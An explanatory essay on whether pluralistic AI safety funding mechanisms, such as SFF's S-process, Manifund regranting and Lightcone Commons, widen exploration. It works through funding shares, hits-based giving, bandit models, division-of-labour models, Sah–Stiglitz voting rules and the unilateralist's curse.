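# Pluralistic AI safety funding: do many judges fund more exploration?

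## What are these funding mechanisms, and how much AI safety money do they move?

AI safety research is work on keeping advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Outside the AI companies, much of it depends on philanthropic grants, and most of that money comes through Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), it gave $409 million of the roughly $566 million that the field's main funders gave in 2025. Its staff find and investigate most of the grants. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna.

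A much smaller amount of money moves through pluralistic funding, in which several judges can each get a project funded without the others' agreement. The largest example is the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mostly gives away money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn on the advice of a changing panel. Other programmes give individuals a budget to grant to projects, or post proposals on a public website where anyone can fund them.

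One argument for spreading out funding decisions is that if one foundation supplies most of a field's money, its staff's view of what is promising largely decides what anyone tries. Even if the staff are sensible, a researcher whose idea they find unconvincing has few other places to take it and may well choose a safer project or another job. The idea then never produces the results that could have changed the staff's minds. The essay *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026) adds that the number of grantmakers in a field is a poor measure of concentration, because their size and how heavily grantees rely on each of them also matter.

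A central funder can also miss a project because its staff lack time. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking expects to keep refusing many proposals, "even good ones", and names staff time as the main constraint. Extra judges would help with this problem even if they agreed with Coefficient's staff about everything, but they would help with the first problem only if they disagreed. In an appeal to other donors, Coefficient Giving wrote that new funders could back areas and organisations that Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, is not well placed to support.

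### Exploration, exploitation and contrarian bets

A research agenda is a connected programme of research with its own account of the problem and its own methods. One example is developmental interpretability, whose proponents think the way to understand a neural network is to study how its internal structure forms during training. They borrow much of their mathematics from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics.

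Exploration is spending to learn whether an untested line of research is good. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026), four people with budgets from Manifund gave $143,000 in August 2023 to start Timaeus, an organisation focused on developmental interpretability. The reviewer of the grant in Manifund's *Reviewing AI safety regranting* felt poorly placed to judge whether the agenda would succeed, but still thought the grant was a good one.

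Exploitation means funding lines of work already believed to be good, and the term is not meant as a criticism. For example, Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research to expand its work. Redwood helped found AI control, the design of safeguards that should work even if a model is acting against its overseers.

A contrarian bet is a grant to work that most informed judges in the field would decline to fund. These bets are hard to identify because public records seldom show who declined to fund a project. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) comes closest to showing this, because it splits each recommendation among three groups of evaluators, called tracks. Of the $1,014,000 recommended for PIBBSS, a group that brings ideas from biology and the social sciences to alignment, $1,002,000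 came from the three evaluators on the Freedom Track, $12,000 from the six on the Main Track, and nothing from the three on the Fairness Track. The gap may exaggerate the disagreement, since evaluators have less reason to add money to a project that is already well funded. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organisations, had a similar split ($1,561,000 from Freedom, $46,000 from Main), but its president was a Main Track evaluator, so a recusal could explain part of the difference.

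A grant can be exploratory without being contrarian. Timaeus had no track record in 2023, but two respected alignment researchers, Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth, endorsed its agenda. Large foundations explore too. Coefficient Giving's biggest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, Geoffrey Irving's new alignment organisation. There is little doubt that pluralistic funders try new things, so the more interesting question is whether they try things that a central staff would have passed over.

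### Judges, purses and viewpoints

Advocates of pluralistic funding tend to conflate the number of judges, the number of independent budgets and the number of viewpoints, but these numbers can differ.

For most of its history, SFF has had many evaluators but essentially one funder. It had twelve evaluators in 2024, according to its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), and twelve again in 2025. Tallinn was the only funder in both years, when recommendations totaled $19.01 million and $34.33 million respectively. He also decided how much to defer to each evaluator and could adjust the final amounts. Having twelve evaluators protects an applicant against one evaluator's blind spot, but not against the funder losing interest.

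Tallinn is paying for $34.10 million of SFF's 2026 Main Round and Moskovitz for $29.03 million. Manifund describes the round as SFF's first with more than one funder, which is not quite right. *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists three, though Tallinn supplied about 92% of that round's $9.6 million. The 2026 round differs in how much the second funder is giving. Moskovitz was already the main source of Coefficient Giving's money, so his funding is new to SFF but hardly new to the field. Applicants can now receive his money through two different sets of judges.

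Other funds pool money from many donors but choose grants centrally. The Astralis Foundation has well over a dozen donors, none of them dominant, and its own team chooses the grants. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) also has many donors, but only roughly one full-time member of staff. If an applicant fails to persuade that person, the number of donors doesn't help.

Separate budgets also do not guarantee independent opinions. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, was the first to fund Timaeus on Manifund, and Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* reports that Rachel Weinberg and Ryan Kidd then added money from their own budgets because he had endorsed it. A grants database would show three independent decisions, but the second and third probably depended largely on the first. SFF's 2025 round shows that a single source of money can fund differing opinions. All $754,000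 for the biosecurity group SecureBio came from the Main Track, and all $195,000 for the AI & Democracy Foundation came from the Fairness Track. Some of that difference is by design, because applicants could flag their work for the two specialised tracks.

### The mechanisms

In regranting, a funder gives individuals, called regrantors, a budget to grant to others on their own judgment. Manifund runs the best-known regranting programme for AI safety, in which 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025.

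SFF uses the S-process to run its rounds. Several evaluators state how much they value each additional dollar to each applicant, and an algorithm turns those values into grants. SFF also has around 40 people with personal budgets for speculation grants, which are fast grants made before a round's decisions. Lightcone Commons, a newer platform, offers a version of the S-process to many funders at once.

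On a public grant platform, applicants post proposals that donors can read and fund directly. Manifund is both a public grant platform and a regranting programme. It also hosts grantmaking.ai, which in 2026 divided $1 million among 33 of 581 applications.

Small open funds keep a pool of money and accept applications continuously. The Long-Term Future Fund was the main one in AI safety until it closed in August 2026, and the Transformative AI Fund has replaced it. EA Funds, which runs the new fund, argues that open applications bring in projects nobody thought to ask for.

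Retroactive funding pays for work after its results are known. The sums in AI safety are still tiny. The Corrigibility Research Fund, a programme for research on AI systems that accept correction, had paid $75,000 in retroactive prizes by autumn 2026.

### A short history

The Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017, when few others were making grants in AI safety. It relied largely on part-time grantmakers who spent most of their time doing the kind of work it funded, as its outgoing head explains in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026). Over nine years it made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000 each.

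The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) followed in 2019. Its first S-process round, in the last quarter of that year, distributed $2.01 million, and its two 2021 rounds distributed a total of $19.4 million, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*.

Regranting began in 2022 with the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Manifund (2023) reports that the fund's staff judged it very promising for finding new projects and people. The fund closed when the exchange collapsed that November. Manifund revived the model in 2023 and planned to allocate about $2 million in the second half of the year. A single anonymous donor gave $1.5 million, most of the first pool. In the same year, Lightcone Infrastructure, a Berkeley nonprofit, ran a faster grant round with about five evaluators. Tallinn was the primary funder, according to its announcement,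 *Launching Lightspeed Grants*.

Several large funders backing one set of judges is therefore a recent development. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, launched Lightcone Commons in July 2026. Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) tentatively lists $10 million from Tallinn (on condition that others match it), about $5 million from Moskovitz, and smaller amounts from two anonymous donors, two funds and two individuals. No funder or evaluator can block another's grant. Habryka first expected $15–25 million for the opening round; by November the platform's forecast was about $45 million.

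### How much money

The table gives the bulletin's figures as of November 1, 2026. Many are estimates. The last column shows which funders count as pluralistic.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Pluralistic? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | Staffed grantmaker, mainly Moskovitz and Tuna's money | $409M | $1,000M | No |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M | No |
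| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors | $60M | $200M | No |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30M | $100M | No |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund with one team | no figure | $100M | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | S-process rounds | $35M | $64M | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons | S-process for many funders | $0 | $45M | Yes |
| AISTOF | Pooled fund, about one staff member | ~$15M | $40M | Wider count |
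| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation | $10M | $20M | No |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation making small, fast grants | ~$0 | $11M | Wider count |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | New fund based in Berlin | no figure | ~$10M | Wider count |
| Manifund | Regranting and public platform | $6M | $8M | Yes |
| Long-Term Future Fund, then Transformative AI Fund | Small open fund | $1.2M | $4M | Wider count |
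| Total | | $566M | $1,852M | |

The strict count includes only SFF, Lightcone Commons and Manifund, because in each of them any one of several people can cause a grant to be made. They moved $41 million in 2025, or 7.2% of the total, and should move about $117 million in 2026, or 6.3%. The wider count adds four small funds. A single team makes the decisions at each, so none is internally pluralistic, but applicants rejected by a large foundation can still apply to them. Including these funds raises the shares to 10.1% in 2025 and 9.8% in 2026.

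Neither count includes Coefficient Giving. It has 43 grantmaking staff on AI-focused teams and has considerably loosened its approval process, but a typical grant still needs active sign-off from a second person.

The small drop in the strict share means little. The OpenAI Foundation has published no list of its AI resilience grants, and without the estimated $250 million for them, the 2026 share is 7.3%. For 2025, part of Coefficient's $409 million comes from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient's own figure for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding is $351 million, and using it would raise the pluralistic share to 8.1%. Some money is counted in two rows, such as AISTOF's grants through Manifund ($1.75 million in 2025), but too little to matter. A good deal of other money is not counted in any row, including the Alignment Project, a £27 million research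 fund that the UK's AI Security Institute runs with outside partners. Counting that would lower the share.

Coefficient's own share falls much further, from 72% to 54%. The combined share of the OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis rises from 16% to 35%. All four make their decisions in the conventional way, so pluralistic mechanisms did not cause the drop in Coefficient's share. The field is gaining funders faster than it is gaining mechanisms that let a single judge approve a grant.

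Dollars are also a poor measure of exploration, since a small grant can test an idea as well as a large one. Coefficient's public lists show 232 grants in 2025. SFF recommended 88 and donors on Manifund funded 144 projects, also 232 in total. The average was about $1.8 million at Coefficient and $177,000 at the other two combined. SFF and Manifund thus funded as many grants with roughly a tenth of the money, although one large Coefficient grant may pay for a dozen lines of work inside an organisation. The amount each judge moves differs just as sharply. In a recruiting post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient tells applicants that a new AI grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. SFF's twelve evaluators together moved about that much in 2025.

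Supporters claim that these arrangements widen exploration, because when more people can approve grants, more kinds of alignment research get tried, including contrarian bets. They also claim that failing projects end sooner, because no single funder has years of support to defend and each is free to stop funding. These claims are in tension, since a failing project also needs only one funder's approval to continue.

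## When does it pay a research funder to back projects that will probably fail?

A funder might back a project that will probably fail because success would be worth enough to make the grant a good bet anyway, or because a short trial could show whether the project deserves more money. The second reason justifies the grant only if the funder stops paying when the results disappoint, while the first can justify it even if the funder never checks on the project again.

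### Hits-based giving

Funders who practice hits-based giving accept that most of their grants will achieve little, because a few very large successes can make up for the rest. Holden Karnofsky made the case for this approach in a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, which he helped run at the time. He compares two $1 million grants, one that is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths and one that has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and otherwise achieves nothing. Each prevents 500 deaths on average, so Karnofsky considers them equally promising. He would fund work that is more than 90% likely to fail if its expected value were high enough.

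This makes risky grants acceptable, but it doesn't show that they tend to be better. Karnofsky relies partly on historical examples to argue that they do. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the agricultural research behind the Green Revolution, which by a common estimate saved over a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick was the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill, according to Jonathan Eig's history of the pill. Conservative donors spent heavily on changing the American legal profession without being able to predict whether they would succeed. Karnofsky chose these cases because their effects were large, whether or not the effects were good. He also argues that foundations suit such work because they don't need to make a profit or persuade a wide audience.

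Karnofsky argues that a compromise among many people with different views will probably be defensible but is unlikely to be extraordinary. He therefore wants few people involved in each decision, and ideally wants the person who knows most about the subject to make it. He also worries that staff who expect to justify a grant in public will avoid grants whose merits are hard to summarise. Open Philanthropy therefore approved the basic idea of a grant first and had other staff write the public explanation afterwards. Every grant still needed approval from both Karnofsky and Cari Tuna.

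This is an argument against requiring judges to agree, but it doesn't show how many judges there should be. It applies to pluralistic funding, where one judge's approval can be enough, and Manifund uses the idea of hits to justify its regranting programme. It applies equally to a foundation that trusts its specialists. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, which updates the 2016 essay, includes "We don't require consensus" among its principles.

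Skewed returns also make it hard to judge a funder by its average grant. Suppose one in 100 of Funder A's grants is a hit, compared with one in 50 of Funder B's. All hits are equally valuable, and the other grants achieve nothing. B's grants are then twice as good on average. After 50 grants, however, A has a 61% chance of having had no hits and B has a 36% chance, so a record without hits is only weak evidence about which funder is better. If A gets a hit in its first 50 grants, its average will look at least twice as good as it is. Comparing their typical grants is even less informative, because both funders' typical grant achieves nothing.

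### Learning by trying

The multi-armed bandit is the standard model of learning by trying. A gambler faces several slot machines, or arms, with unknown payoff rates, and can learn about an arm only by playing it. The gambler may give up a better payoff now by playing an uncertain arm, but what they learn can improve every later choice, and that expected improvement is called the value of information.

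Suppose a funder can pay for only one project at a time. A safe project yields 10 units of value a year for five years. A contrarian project has a 10% chance of yielding 60 units a year and otherwise yields nothing, and one year is enough to find out whether it works.

| Strategy | Expected value in year 1 | Expected value in years 2–5 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fund the safe project throughout | 10 | 40 | 50 |
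| Try the contrarian project, switch if it fails | 6 | 24 + 36 | 66 |
| Fund the contrarian project throughout | 6 | 24 | 30 |

In the middle row, the 24 comes from a 10% chance of four more years at 60 units a year, and the 36 comes from a 90% chance of four years back on the safe project.

The contrarian project yields an average of only 6 units a year, so a funder who ranked projects by their averages would never try it. Trying it is worthwhile here only because the funder drops it if it fails. Each extra year the funder takes to drop it lowers the total by 9 units, to 57 if the decision takes two years and 48 if it takes three. At three years, the result is worse than if the funder had never tried the project. The two claims about pluralistic funding should therefore be considered together, because if more judges meant more contrarian projects but the failures kept their funding, the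 field could end up worse off.

Being able to stop also changes which projects are worth trying. To be worth trying, this project needs a chance of success of just under 4% if the funder will drop failures after a year, and about 17% if the funder is committed to all five years.

Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, argues in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the potential upside of hits-based grants can more than make up for the lack of learning. That can be true only if the gamble yields more on average than the safe project. In this example, success would have to yield more than 100 units a year instead of 60.

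### Two rules for choosing an arm

With many arms, working out every possible sequence of choices quickly becomes impractical. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) traces two well-known rules to William Thompson in 1933 and John Gittins in 1979.

The Gittins index gives each arm a single number, and the gambler plays the arm with the highest one. The tutorial *The Gittins Index* (2025) describes this as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. For the contrarian project, the index is the amount a safe project would have to pay each year for the funder to be indifferent about which to start with. Over five years, that amount is about 21 units. The safe project pays only 10, so the funder should try the contrarian one. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* describes the index as combining an arm's expected payoff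 with the value of the information from playing it. Here the expected payoff is 6, and the remaining 15 or so is the value of information. After a failed year, the index drops to zero.

Gittins proved his rule optimal for an endless series of plays in which later payoffs count for steadily less. The same comparison works over a fixed five years when only one arm is uncertain, as in this example, but it may not be optimal when several are.

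Thompson sampling is simpler. Before each play, the gambler randomly draws a possible payoff for each arm, in line with current beliefs, and plays the arm with the highest draw. Until the funder tests it, the contrarian project has a 10% chance of winning each year's draw. Over five years this yields an average of about 53 units, well short of 66, because 59% of the time the funder never tries the project. Thompson sampling does much better over thousands of plays, but a research funder has far fewer.

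### Where research grants differ from slot machines

A slot machine pays out at once, but an alignment agenda may take years to produce anything, and experts may then disagree about whether the results matter. In the example, trying the contrarian project still beats the safe one unless the funder mistakes more than four in nine failures for successes and keeps paying for them. Delay is harder to deal with, both in the example and in the theory. When *Reinforcement Learning* appeared, nobody had found an equivalent of the Gittins index for problems with delayed rewards.

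Payoffs also change. The proof behind the Gittins index assumes that an arm stays the same while nobody plays it. In AI research, a new kind of model can make a promising method obsolete or an abandoned one practical, so a funder may have good reason to return to a method that failed.

A funder might try an agenda only once or twice, so the 10% in the example would be somebody's judgement rather than an observed frequency. Coefficient Giving suspects that its models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and treats this as a practical reason to favour lower-risk grants. If the contrarian project's real chance were 3%, trying it for a year would yield about 48 units on average. That is 2 units less than the safe project, compared with a gain of 16 if the 10% is right. Overconfidence therefore loses the funder little in this example, provided the funder still stops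 when the year's trial fails.

Finally, a researcher whose renewal depends on the first year's results has a reason to choose work that quickly produces something presentable, which may mean abandoning the unusual part of the idea. Good researchers may also refuse to leave a secure job for a one-year trial. Coefficient Giving sometimes makes multi-year grants so that organisations can hire and grow with confidence. These grants help with recruitment, but the funder takes longer to drop projects that fail.

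### Dividing researchers among approaches

In the bandit example, one decision-maker tries one project at a time, but a research field can pursue several at once. Philosophers of science have asked how a field should divide its researchers among projects, and whether researchers would divide themselves well if left to choose on their own.

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists trying to find the structure of a molecule. They all agree that one of two methods is more promising, so they all use it, even though the other might be the one that works. In one version of his model, a method with *n* workers succeeds with probability *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *p* is its chance of success with unlimited workers and *k* measures how quickly the probability approaches *p* as workers are added. He assumes that at most one method can succeed.

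With 100 workers, *k* = 0.1, and values of *p* of 0.6 and 0.3, the field has a 60% chance of success if everyone uses the better method, and the hundredth person adds almost nothing to that chance. Kitcher's formula for the best division puts about 53 people on the better method and 47 on the worse one, which raises the chance to 89%.

Self-interest can produce nearly the same result. Suppose whoever solves the problem wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to get it. Some chemists will then prefer the less crowded method. With these numbers they split about 67 to 33, and the field's chance of success is still about 89%.

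The result changes when a method needs a critical mass of workers. One person who switches to a neglected method then achieves nothing, so nobody switches. Kitcher suggests that lab directors who can move whole groups solve this problem. A funder who can pay for an entire team could do the same, but a judge who can pay only one salary could not. Adding judges with small budgets may therefore do little for agendas that need a team.

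Kitcher assumes that researchers know roughly how likely each method is to work. Slightly weakening two of the assumptions behind his model qualitatively changes its behaviour, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a summary of work by Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon. Their 2009 paper, *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, presents a model in which researchers have to discover which approaches are promising. The landscape is a grid of 10,201 research approaches with two hills, where height represents the significance of an approach's results. Some simulated scientists work alone, "followers" prefer approaches that others have tried, and "mavericks" avoid them.

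Groups of ten mavericks found both peaks in 99% of runs, taking an average of 80 rounds. Ten scientists working alone found both in 95% of runs, and those successful runs took an average of 6,075 rounds. Groups of ten followers never found both. Adding ten mavericks to 400 followers increased the share of significant approaches that the group explored from 17% to 28%. But research costs nothing in this model, so it can't show how many mavericks a funder should pay for.

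Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, found errors in the code for two of the three strategies. On flat ground, the scientists working alone stood still 98% of the time. Groups of ten that wandered at random until they reached a hill, then climbed it, took an average of 249 rounds to find both peaks. Mavericks were still faster, but by a factor of about three instead of 76. Alexander and colleagues also found that whether dividing labour helps depends on the shape of the landscape, which researchers may have no way of knowing. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, is more favourable to dividing labour. She attributes the original model's suggestion that everyone should be a maverick to implausible modelling choices, and builds an alternative in which a mixture of explorers and followers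 helps, with one restriction.

In 2010, the philosopher Kevin Zollman used a bandit problem to model a network of scientists choosing between two methods. Each scientist uses whichever method currently looks better and sees only the results of immediate neighbours. Groups with fewer connections settled on the better method more often. In a fully connected group, one misleading result reaches everybody, and if they all abandon the better method, nobody produces the evidence that would correct the mistake.

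Zollman's real-world example is stomach ulcers. In 1954 a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, and most researchers gave up on the theory that bacteria cause ulcers. The study had used a stain that does not show the relevant bacterium well. The theory recovered only in the 1980s, and two of the researchers who revived it won a Nobel Prize in 2005. Stubborn scientists can protect a group against this kind of mistake, but disagreement was useful in Zollman's simulations only if it eventually ended, and groups of stubborn, poorly connected scientists often failed to agree at all.

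In *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016) showed that the benefit of fewer connections disappears under other parameter values, and they think reducing communication is generally bad advice. This weakens any case for funders to hide results from one another, but leaves intact the case for having a funder pay to test an unpopular approach and then publish the results.

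These models support spreading effort across approaches once extra effort on the most promising one adds little. They don't show how much diversity a real field needs, or that having many funders is the best way to get it.

### Objections to hits-based reasoning

A funder who expects 90% of grants to fail can explain away almost any failure. Suppose the funder in the bandit example can try a new contrarian project every time one fails. The best policy is to keep trying until the final year, which yields an average of about 81 units. But 66% of funders who follow it would never find a success, and would finish with 10 units instead of the 50 they would have got from the safe project. Nobody could distinguish these funders from ones with bad judgement by their results alone.

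Coefficient Giving partly addresses this problem by trying to fund only projects with clear goals. Its staff also forecast each grant's chance of success and track how the forecasts turn out. If they give each of 50 grants a 10% chance, about five should succeed, and outsiders could check this if the forecasts were public. These forecasts test whether staff know how often projects succeed, but they are much less useful for judging whether a success was large enough to make up for the failures.

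Another objection is that people pick out the hits afterwards. Anyone can find a few triumphs in a century of philanthropy, and listing them doesn't show what the failures cost. Karnofsky acknowledges possible survivorship bias but replies that he wasn't choosing from a huge pool, because the donors he names would probably all have been on a short list of prominent philanthropists in their fields. His reply helps, but it leaves out the failures of other donors on those lists. Peter Wildeford proposed a more direct test in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* and offered $1,500 to anyone who would carry it out.

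Coefficient Giving now lists hits of its own, including David Baker's work on using machine learning to design proteins, which it began funding in 2017. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It also lists disappointments, such as research on gene drives against malaria, which has advanced the science but hasn't yet saved lives. The funder chose these examples itself, so they show that hits happen but not how often.

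The objection most specific to AI safety is that there may be little time left to use what a funder learns. In the worked example, trying the contrarian project yields 16 units more than the safe one over five years, 6 more over three and 1 more over two, but 4 fewer over one. Kitcher similarly concludes that dividing researchers among competing theories stops being worthwhile when acting immediately is valuable enough.

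One reply is that a very large potential benefit can justify a long shot even if the funder learns nothing from it, as in Karnofsky's original argument. Another is that the funder can make the trial smaller. If it spends only a tenth of the first year's budget on the contrarian project, the loss from the trial falls from 4 units to 0.4, and the advantage over two years rises from 1 unit to 4.6. This assumes that a small trial is as informative as a large one and that a successful project could then absorb the whole budget. Both assumptions are more plausible for a few researchers testing an idea than for work that needs a large team or expensive computing. If only one year remains, even a small trial produces a slight loss, because the funder has no later grant in which to use the result.

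## What changes when one yes among many judges is enough?

Most informed judges will turn down a contrarian project, so its chances depend heavily on how many of them have to approve it. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared a hierarchy, where every judge must approve a project, with a polyarchy, where any one approval is enough. They found that a hierarchy rejects more good projects and a polyarchy accepts more bad ones. Open Philanthropy was a hierarchy of two when it required both Karnofsky and Tuna to approve every grant, while Manifund's regranting programme is a polyarchy.

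Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the analysis to any number of judges. Suppose *n* judges each approve a project with probability *p*, independently of one another. The project's chance of funding is then:

- *p*^*n* if all of them must approve.
- 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* if any one may approve, since (1 − *p*)^*n* is the chance that everyone says no.
- the sum of C(*n*, *j*) *p*^*j* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*) for *j* from *k* to *n* if at least *k* must approve. C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* judges out of *n*, and under majority rule *k* is the smallest whole number above *n*/2.

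In this example, five judges each approve a good contrarian project with probability 0.3 and a bad one with probability 0.1. One application in ten is for a good project. The table shows what happens to 1,000 applications.

| Yeses needed | Chance for a good project | Chance for a bad project | Good projects funded | Bad projects funded | Good share of grants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
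| One | 83% | 41% | 83 | 369 | 18% |
| Two | 47% | 8% | 47 | 73 | 39% |
| Three (majority) | 16% | 0.9% | 16 | 8 | 68% |
| Five | 0.2% | 0.001% | 0.2 | 0.01 | 96% |

These calculations and the ones that follow assume that the judges decide independently. If all five always agreed, every rule would give a good project a 30% chance of funding and a bad one a 10% chance, the same as a single judge would.

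### When the extra good projects are worth the money

Funding every project that gets at least one yes, instead of only those that win a majority, adds 67 good projects and 361 bad ones. If bad projects achieve nothing, the change pays for itself when a good project is worth more than about 6.4 times the cost of a grant.

Requiring two yeses may be better than either rule, though. Sah and Stiglitz derive a condition for the best number of yeses. In this example, two is best when a good project is worth between about 3 and 9 grants, and one is best between 9 and 33. Above 33, the funder should fund everyone without review. In Karnofsky's example of a long shot, success was worth ten times the safe alternative, which is just enough to favour one yes.

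The best rule also depends on who applies. If only one applicant in 50 were good, a good project would have to be worth about 46 grants before funding on one yes became the best rule. Sah and Stiglitz prove more generally that the worse the pool of projects, the more agreement a committee should require. A regrantor who seeks out promising researchers can therefore justify acting alone more easily than a judge reviewing weak open applications.

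The cost of a grant includes what the money could otherwise have funded. Suppose a funder can afford only 24 grants. Majority rule would give it about 16 good projects. If it instead chose 24 at random from all projects with at least one yes, it would get about four. Letting one yes decide makes most sense when a funder has more money than it needs for the projects its judges can agree on.

Funding a project on one yes also takes more reviewing. In Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy, a second judge looks at a project only if the first rejects it, while in their hierarchy the second looks only if the first approves. Because most answers in the example are no, the polyarchy needs an average of 4.0 reviews per application and the hierarchy only 1.1. A funder short of staff time therefore can't fix the problem just by having more of its existing staff give second chances.

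A polyarchy can also have too many judges. With 13 judges, the number of regrantors Manifund had in 2025, a good project in the example has a 99% chance of funding and a bad one has a 75% chance. Only 13% of grants then go to good projects, barely better than choosing applicants at random. The best number of judges is five if a good project is worth ten grants, and eight if it is worth 20. Limited budgets reduce this problem in practice, since a regrantor who can afford only a few grants has to be choosier.

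Judges may also become choosier when they know that one yes is enough. For *The Dual Function of Organizational Structure*, Piezunka and Schilke asked people to act as venture capital partners and vote on nine startups, in groups that were meant to have five members. In one experiment, participants approved an average of 3.49 startups when a single yes would trigger the investment and 4.48 when it took three. If all the startups were equally appealing, this caution would lower a startup's chance of investment under the one-yes rule from 97% to 91%, still far above its 50% chance under the three-yes rule. Caution can have a larger effect in a real firm. When the venture capital firm Draper Fisher Jurvetson began letting a single vote trigger an investment, its partners became so much less willing to vote yes that the change did not have the intended effect.

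### Averages and champions

Many science funders average their reviewers' scores, which favours projects that nobody dislikes. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ranks applications by average score and mostly funds them in that order. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, tested whether scientists would do the same. They asked biomedical researchers who had won NIH grants which projects they would fund, based on real project abstracts with invented review scores. The researchers would accept an average score 0.1 points lower if the variance, a measure of how widely the scores are spread, was higher by 1.

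The table applies that exchange rate to three invented projects, scored from 1 to 9, with 9 the best.

| Project | Scores | Average | Average plus 0.1 × variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| B | 9, 9, 9, 3, 3 | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| C | 9, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.8 | 6.1 |

A funder that averages would choose A, and the scientists would choose B. Neither would choose C, which has one enthusiastic supporter. Under a champion rule, one judge's strong support is enough. A funder that required at least one score of 9 would fund B and C but not A.

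Averaging is a problem partly because scores are capped. A reviewer who thinks a project could be worth a hundred ordinary ones can still give it only a 9. If reviewers instead estimated value without a cap, a project with one estimate of 100 and four of zero would average 20 and beat a project that all five reviewers put at 7.

Champion rules are common in venture capital. Malenko, Nanda and colleagues (2020) surveyed 55 of the largest US venture capital firms for *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation*, and 35 responded. For the earliest investments, 60% let a single partner go ahead whatever the others thought, and another 30% did so unless somebody vetoed the deal. The same firms mostly required broader agreement for later investments. In the final version of the paper, *Catching outliers*, the firms say they use the champion rule because it helps them catch outliers.

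Malenko and colleagues explain why this could be sensible. In their model, a startup's value is the sum of several characteristics, such as its technology and its market, and each partner can judge only one. If extreme values are common enough, an outstanding startup probably has one extraordinary strength and is mediocre otherwise. Most partners will then see a mediocre characteristic, so a majority vote will often reject the startup. In a simulation with five partners and 25 investments, the fund had a 55.7% chance of at least one tenfold return under the champion rule, compared with 20.2% under majority rule and 15% under unanimity. The simulation assumes that what each partner sees is independent of what the others see, which Malenko and colleagues say exaggerates the difference.

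The champion rule loses its advantage when extreme values are rare, or when partners care too much about their own pet projects. The advantage also depends on strengths making up for weaknesses, which may not happen in a research project. If one judge correctly spots a fatal flaw in the central argument, another judge's admiration for the team doesn't help. The model therefore suits funding talented people with a rough idea better than funding a specific proof or method that a specialist can check.

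Some evidence suggests that disagreement among judges is itself a good sign. Gius (2024), in *Disagreement Predicts Startup Success*, examined 67 startup competitions in which judges scored 2,650 companies. Among companies with the same average score, those that divided the judges more went on to raise more money and earn more revenue, and they were no more likely to fail. Gius's explanation is that rivals quickly copy an idea everyone likes, so only a disputed idea can give a company a lasting advantage. The finding may not carry over to alignment research, where it is good for others to copy a useful idea. There is also little direct evidence from science. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, finds that experiments on peer review have largely not explored how funders should combine individual evaluations.

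### When a grant could do harm

The same formula is more worrying if a bad project can do harm as well as waste money. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider several people who all want to do good and can each take some action alone. Each person estimates the action's value with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. The most optimistic person therefore decides for everyone, and harmful actions happen too often even though nobody is selfish or biased. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

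In their basic model, the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If an action's true value is −1, one person has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it beneficial. The chance that at least one person makes this mistake is about 50% with four people and 89% with 13.

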